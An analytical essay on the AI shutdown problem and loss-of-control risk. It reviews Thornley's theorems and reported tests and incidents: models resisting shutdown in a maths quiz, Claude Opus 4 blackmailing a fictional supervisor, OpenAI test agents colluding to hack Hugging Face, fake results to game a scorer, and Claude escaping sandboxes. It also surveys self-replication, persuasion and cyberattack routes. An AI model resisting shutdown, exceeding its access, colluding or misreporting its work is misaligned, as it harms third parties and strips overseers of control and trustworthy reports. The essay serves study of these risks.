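Russell is right on the narrow point, because his example shows that a machine can try to preserve itself without being built to do so. But the objective he wrote contained only coffee, and LeCun is right that a suitable safeguard changes the answer, as the 50-point penalty did above. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who moderated the thread, thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle mismatches between a machine's values and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not.

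Companies now sell AI agents that choose their own steps through long tasks, which weakens another argument LeCun made in 2019. He said then that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because each was trained in advance and then carried out its task with no regard to the objective.

### Why indifference is hard to specify

According to Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), a working safeguard would have to produce an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

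One idea is to make the agent indifferent to the button by giving it points for being off. In the worked example, it must get exactly 100 points, the amount it would expect to earn by running undisturbed. At 99 points it still has a reason to disable the switch, and at 101 it has a reason to get itself switched off. If it discovers a way to earn 2 points per step, the right number rises to 200. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that adjusts automatically. Thornley sees some promise in this but notes that other researchers have found ways such agents still fail to be safely switchable. An indifferent agent would also have no reason to repair a broken switch.

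Thornley, a philosopher, proves three theorems about the difficulty. The first links preferences to tampering. Let *U* be the value the agent places on staying on and *P* the value it places on shutdown. If it leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability *g*; if it interferes, the probability falls to *f*. For an agent that maximises expected value, the gain from interfering is

[*fP* + (1 − *f*)*U*] − [*gP* + (1 − *g*)*U*] = (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*),

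which is positive whenever *U* is greater than *P*. Thornley reaches the same conclusion from weaker conditions, one of which is that the agent does not mind tampering as such.

His second theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom be indifferent to being shut down. Imagine an agent that discovers facts, prefers more of them to fewer, and can find between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and five in a long run, it must prefer four in a short run to five in a long one, which gives it a reason to cause a shutdown. It must also prefer five in a long run to two in a short one, which gives it a reason to prevent a shutdown. There are 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, and the agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of them.

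Customers want patient agents, but the third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control its off switch. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101.

Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could be sure of the result. An agent that loses reward for blocking the button may learn only not to block it, and may still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. The dislike might also last throughout training but be too weak to hold when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity.

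Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, which should lower the value an agent places on carrying on. Russell's own remedy, a machine unsure what people want, relies on the same point. The objection is good, but it works only if the agent cares what people want.

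In a follow-up paper, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent does not rank a long run against a short one, so it has no reason to give anything up for more time. Researchers have trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, but Thorstad points out a drawback. If pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, these agents press it only about half the time, however many coins they could collect in the longer run.

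### What the conclusion rests on

The argument mainly assumes that the machine has a persistent objective, foresight and the ability to act. The objective has to last beyond the moment when someone reaches for the switch, but it doesn't have to be permanent. LeCun is right that the coffee robot loses its reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee, but people are most likely to need the switch while the robot is still working. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes Omohundro's separate claim that rational agents will protect their goals from change. Even if that paper is right, a robot whose current goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stay on.

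Foresight and the ability to act are easier to check. Thornley notes that MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, has no information that people can shut it down and no way to stop them. An agent with access to the internet and its own source of computing power might be able to foresee a shutdown and prevent it. Even then, it would resist only if the gain from resisting exceeded the loss, so in the worked example the loss would have to be less than about 50 points.

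These premises show that a machine would have a reason to resist, but not that it would resist. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Russell's picture of a machine that eliminates people to protect itself requires a fourth premise, that the machine's objective gives little weight to what people want.

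Thorstad doubts that premise. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. A model can therefore recognise a terrible plan, but the simulated attacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5 suggest that this is poor evidence of what it would do as an agent. In the worked example, a 50-point aversion to tampering would be enough to keep the switch working. But nobody can yet measure how strong such an aversion is in a trained network, or how strong it would need to be.

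## What tests and incidents show about disobedient AI

Since 2025, researchers have staged many tests in which someone tries to stop or restrict a model, to see what it does. Nothing real is at stake in these tests, and the model may suspect that. In 2026, models also broke into or misused computers belonging to real organisations. Nearly all of those incidents began as tests too, but they affected real people, so they are harder to dismiss as role-play.

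### A maths quiz with a shutdown notice

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave leading models a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem, and partway through it received a message that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model got round the shutdown and answered more problems. According to Thorstad, the study covered thirteen models, and the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

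Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt it. When Palisade added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Palisade reduced Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent by explaining that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when told to prioritise shutdown over "literally any other instruction".

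Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which order to follow. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), they rebuilt the quiz and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times with each of several sets of instructions.

| Version of the quiz | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
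| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure makes Gemini look worse than it was. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. (A perfect score over 1,000 runs is still compatible with a small failure rate. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.)

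Gemini's written reasoning often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. In 33 per cent of the failures in the first version, the reasoning included speculation that the notice was the real challenge. The second version produced fewer failures, but 89 per cent of them included this speculation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the quiz showed a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, but very little about whether models value their own survival. They did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Palisade's own clarified prompts had worked less well, and the two researchers got the same result when they tried those prompts in their version of the quiz.

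This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the models were afraid to die, but it weakens Russell's argument much less, because his coffee robot has no wish to live either. A model that avoids shutdown to finish a maths quiz is behaving as the robot would. The last row of the table fits too, since LeCun had said the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee. A member of Palisade's team has since agreed that a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, and said Palisade never claimed the models had a general survival motive.

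The remaining disagreement is over how reassuring the 100 per cent figure is. In the discussion below the post, a co-author argued that a goal typed in by a user is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task, because the user can also type in limits. A critic replied that each new task would give a capable model the same reasons to avoid shutdown or gain power, even if it carried no goal over from the last one. The critic also doubted that anyone could list every unwanted act in advance. Both points seem right, since a prompt can tell a model to put shutdown first, but only if somebody has thought to include that instruction.

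Thorstad adds that the quiz was a single task in which nobody stood to be hurt, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from one of the thirteen models. In June 2026, he still treated Palisade's study as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. The models it tested have since been superseded, so its percentages don't describe the systems people use now.

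### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's best-known test gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The full study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), tested versions of the scenario on 16 models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Other scenarios gave models the chance to leak company secrets or let an executive die.

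Conflicting instructions cannot explain all of this. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed out that most of the models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the emails said the replacement would have the same priorities. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others rejected what the emails said about the replacement. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. Suspicion seems to have made the models behave better. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test.

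Within months the test had become hard to use. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model so often recognised the three scenarios. The company wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in similar real situations, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models.

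If Anthropic is right about the cause, the blackmail supports Russell's warning less than it first appears to, because the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story rather than working out that it needed to survive to achieve a goal. The threat to the supervisor would be the same either way. Stopping blackmail in one well-known test also doesn't solve the wider problem. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or coached a human colleague.

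### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent received a piece of software and had to break into it through one specified weakness, then retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, using any other method would count as a failure.

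OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It had also turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, in order to measure what the models could do. Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

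The agents discussed them on a message board they had made themselves. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on a shared internal service, where other agents found it. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

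Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained their flags, so they looked for a way to fool it. Some thought Hugging Face might hold useful clues, and about 700 agents joined an attack on the company. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its flag.

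Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their instructions. "This is arguably unauthorized," one wrote in its reasoning, before noting that it still had a goal to reach. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board, which it took as authorisation. A few refused to take part, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

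Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through monitoring software that uses language models to sort security alerts, and it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It instead used a Chinese model with downloadable weights and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

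OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. By then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. It had missed earlier chances. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI restarted the tests after a repair that happened to wipe an earlier message board.

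OpenAI first said its models had become "hyperfocused" and gone to "extreme lengths" to find the solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it called the incident a "warning shot" and published a less flattering account. A training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded similar cheating, which became more common during the run. The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI found that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

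OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in tests like these and is training models to stop when a task is broken. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI still regards the problem as mostly prosaic.

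### What the agents were after

The incident looks much like the scenario Russell describes, with many copies of a model working together and gaining access to one system after another. But the published evidence suggests that the agents' motive was to raise their test score. METR found that they mainly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. They also tampered with the records of their own actions and planted false results, again targeting the scorer. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained such results. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

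Some of the agents' conduct is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. Several agents submitted their work to learn what the scorer did, which ended their own runs, and left behind a program that would send information to the board. Others ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks and could only help other agents. One agent recruited volunteers by pressing those that had little time left.

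The agents sought access and credentials because these would be useful for many purposes, as Omohundro predicted in 2007. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered resources for what they called the "swarm". For those agents, an instrumental goal had largely replaced the task it was meant to serve. The agents also picked up new goals from messages that other agents had written, which bears on whether models have stable goals at all. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating may have begun when models were trained to work in teams.

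There are reasons to be careful with this reading. METR's researchers had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They found that its analysis often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, a limit that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. The agents took over OpenAI's research cluster after that date, so no outsider has published an account of why they did it. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

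A model with a settled aim of escaping control would pursue access or freedom across unrelated tasks, even when doing so lowered its score, and would take more trouble to hide from people than from a scorer. Little in the July records fits this pattern. OpenAI also didn't lose control in the strict sense, since it could stop the runs once it noticed what they were doing. But it didn't notice for about ten days, and its ability to stop the runs was of little use until it knew it needed to.

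### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic also disclosed cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, three on 30 July and a fourth in September. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

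If testers tell a model that everything is simulated and it then attacks a real company, it has made a mistake, but it may not have disobeyed anyone. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic judged its models more harshly, identifying both motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also introduced a program that detects and blocks attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person.

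When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, it did not tell the model that it was in a simulation. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The institute has stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests.

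The cases closest to ordinary use are also the mildest. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers both tests and work inside the company. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, which Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam.

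Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the July and September cases, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In most of the cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. The earlier incidents had already led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

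### Falling rates

Newer models do better on tests in which their predecessors misbehaved. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and measured how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The Mythos 5.2 result is also relevant to the public version, Fable 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

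The twelvefold drop in misconduct between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is too large to dismiss. Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model, so the drop counts against the idea that misconduct must rise with capability. One would also expect such a drop if the behaviour came from habits that training can change. The gap between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent is probably too small to mean anything.

The drop cannot show how the models behave when they think nobody is testing them. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a small experiment by Peralice, Fable 5.2 took far fewer illicit shortcuts once the prompt mentioned a benchmark, which suggests that a model's behaviour could depend heavily on whether it thinks it is being tested. Developers also know which failures they are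 trying to fix, but before July 2026 few people would have thought to test whether agents working on separate tasks would build a message board.

Even at a rate of 3.1 per cent, misuse becomes likely when there are many agents. If 100 agents each had one independent chance to misuse something outside the sandbox, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. Real deployments have better barriers than a sandbox that Anthropic weakened on purpose, so the true figure should be lower. But agents that can communicate are not independent. At OpenAI, one agent posted the first request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using the board.

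## How a loss of control could lead to catastrophe

Russell fears far greater harm than the break-in at Hugging Face. In June 2026, he said an AI could cause it through persuasion, by copying itself, or by gaining access to robots, weapons and biological laboratories. He did not list cyberattacks separately, but an AI would probably need them for most of these routes, because computer security usually protects weapons and laboratories.

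In February, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio, found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AI has become much better at getting into computer networks since then.

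### Persuading billions

Russell's contrast between Hitler's one microphone and an AI system talking to billions overstates the microphone's role, since Hitler also had a party, a paramilitary force and eventually a state. Still, researchers can test whether conversation persuades people better than broadcasting. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models. Their opinions moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a single fixed message. Tailoring the arguments to each person's attitudes and background added little. Talking to everyone separately would therefore be more persuasive than broadcasting, but not by an order of magnitude.

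In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals before and after chatting by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

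| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models led because they wrote more. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted ones, and the number of claims predicted how far people's opinions moved. Accuracy mattered much less. Participants were nearly as likely to feel their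 partner had lied when the claims were true as when they were false.

In another experiment, AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

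These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion studies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. To have a lasting influence on billions of people, an AI system would therefore have to keep talking to them.

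It would also have to get people to listen. The participants had agreed to a conversation, and Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside the laboratory and found hardly any. In the American midterm elections, one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, and 1.7 per cent replied. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far they spread. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

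At a reply rate of 1.7 per cent, messages to five billion people would start about 85 million conversations. That is far short of Russell's figure, though it would still be the largest propaganda campaign in history. Simon cites an estimate that persuasion by language model costs $48 to $75 for each voter won over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. At $48 each, persuading five billion people would cost $240 billion. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, since both extrapolate from election campaigns to a superintelligent machine, but they show that much of the difficulty would lie in getting people to reply and paying to reach them.

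A popular chatbot already has an audience, so it could avoid most of these costs by slipping its arguments into everyday conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect was probably small because people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. One point could still decide a close election, and a chatbot could cover many subjects at once. But the experiment that comes closest to the covert mass influence Russell describes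 found very little effect.

The studies offer much less evidence on a different danger, that a machine might need to persuade only a few people. An engineer with the right access could be more useful to it than a million voters. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system might sway the people who audit it, but their participants were strangers giving opinions on policy, and none had to break a rule or risk a job. How well AI can persuade a trained employee to do that is still unknown. Other AI systems may be easier to persuade, since in the July attack one agent took another's "GO" as authorisation.

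There are some defences. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models instructed to promote conspiracy theories could substantially increase people's belief in them, but later corrections reversed the effect. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to try. However, the instruction and the refusal work only while the model does what its developers want. The corrections are more reassuring in Russell's scenario, because a person or another machine could supply them.

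### Copying itself

If an AI system copied itself in huge numbers, as Russell fears, shutting it down would be much harder, because the developer could switch off only the copies on its own machines. To copy itself, the system would need access to its own weights, a computer powerful enough to run them, a way to pay for or steal that computer, and a way to keep running once people started looking for it.

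In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models with downloadable weights, from Meta and Alibaba, had copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. The researchers had provided the machine on which the copies ran, so the models faced only the easiest part of the problem. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. With ten attempts at each task, the best of five models scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent cloud computers, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

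Scores then rose quickly. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success rates on its self-replication tests at about 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. But RepliBench measures the steps separately, and a model that can do each one in a test might still fail to do them all in succession against people trying to stop it. A model with a 90 per cent chance of completing each of ten steps would complete all ten only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Its chance would be higher if it could make many attempts or recover from its mistakes.

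A frontier model's size is another obstacle. Suppose it has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. Transferring the file over a connection that carries a billion bits per second would take a little over two hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at ten million bits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, which would give someone time to notice. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. To run, the copy would then need about a terabyte of fast memory on specialised chips, which home computers do not have. A frontier model therefore cannot spread through ordinary laptops and phones as a computer virus does. It has to run in data centres, where someone pays for the electricity and the chips are usually already in use.

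Smaller models with downloadable weights avoid several of these obstacles, because anyone can obtain them and they run on cheaper machines. Russell worries less about them because they are less capable. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from a model of a given size, and a copy already outside the developer's systems does not need to get past the developer's security. It would still need to find computers to run on, and by the end of 2026 the best models had become very good at breaking into computers.

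### Breaking into networks

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one had none and followed many practices that security experts recommend. On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6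 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its test networks before.

The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the newer model's price, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 such attacks. An attacker relying on human experts could never afford to try so many targets at once, so in this respect Russell's emphasis on scale seems better justified for hacking than for persuasion.

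The conditions of the test favoured the models. The AI Security Institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The lack of defenders probably matters most, because an intruder that takes 15 hours gives a good security team plenty of time to respond. Hugging Face did detect and remove its attackers in July. The disabled safeguards matter less to Russell's argument, because he worries about a machine that people no longer control.

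The model might also fail sometimes, despite succeeding in all twelve runs. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all twelve (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even that rate would be remarkable on a network that the institute had expected to last much longer.

Tests on real products suggest that AI models still cannot break the hardest targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "hard" challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any of the "elite" ones. OpenAI nevertheless places both Astra models at its "Critical" level for cyber capability, and the AI Security Institute said its own results support that. Under OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws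 of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Since June, the evidence on this route has shifted towards Russell's view more than the evidence on any other. An attacker that controls a company's network can steal from the company or stop its work, and if the company runs a hospital or a power grid, people may die. But to threaten humanity as a whole, an attacker would have to disable many such systems and keep people from repairing them, or use them to reach something more destructive.

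### Robots, weapons and laboratories

Russell is right that millions of robots already exist. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Most are mechanical arms that do one job and are fixed in one place. They could injure people nearby, and a hostile AI system could use them to wreck a factory, but they could not leave the building. Language models are beginning to control more flexible machines. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, for example, turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. To do without people, though, an AI system would need robots that could mine, build, repair power lines and make more robots, and nobody has built an economy that runs that way.

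Autonomous weapons are the more immediate worry. Russell has campaigned against them for over a decade, and in 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on those beyond meaningful human control. His main argument is that a small group could use them to kill on the scale of a large army, because weapons that choose their own targets don't each need a person to supervise them, whereas a million rifles need a million soldiers to fire them. A machine that had taken over such weapons would have the same advantage, because it would not have to persuade any soldiers to obey.

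Armies already use drones that can complete the last stretch of an attack without a pilot guiding them. To turn such weapons against humanity, an AI system would first have to get into military networks, which are harder to break into than a company's. It would then depend on people to load, fuel and replace the weapons, at least until machines can do those jobs. Governments have set some limits. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against, but neither the agreement nor the resolution is legally binding.

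In the laboratory route, a person could use AI to make something dangerous or, in Russell's version, the AI system could direct the work itself. Official assessments mostly concern people using AI this way. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems for capabilities including chemistry and biology. It reported that the best systems had outperformed experts with doctorates on some of its tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. The 2026 International AI Safety Report noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

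"Could not rule out" is a cautious standard, and a model's good answers to questions do not guarantee that its user will do good laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet and others with only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without, so the models gave no measurable help overall. The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible. The models in the trial are now well over a year old.

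Some laboratories need very few people to run experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply and Ginkgo's automated equipment carried them out. The project tested about 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40 per cent. People still supplied the materials and monitored the equipment. To misuse such a laboratory, an AI system would have to deceive those people, as well as the suppliers who decide what to sell and to whom. Nobody has published a test that combines this kind of deception with the biological work.

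### Whether people would survive

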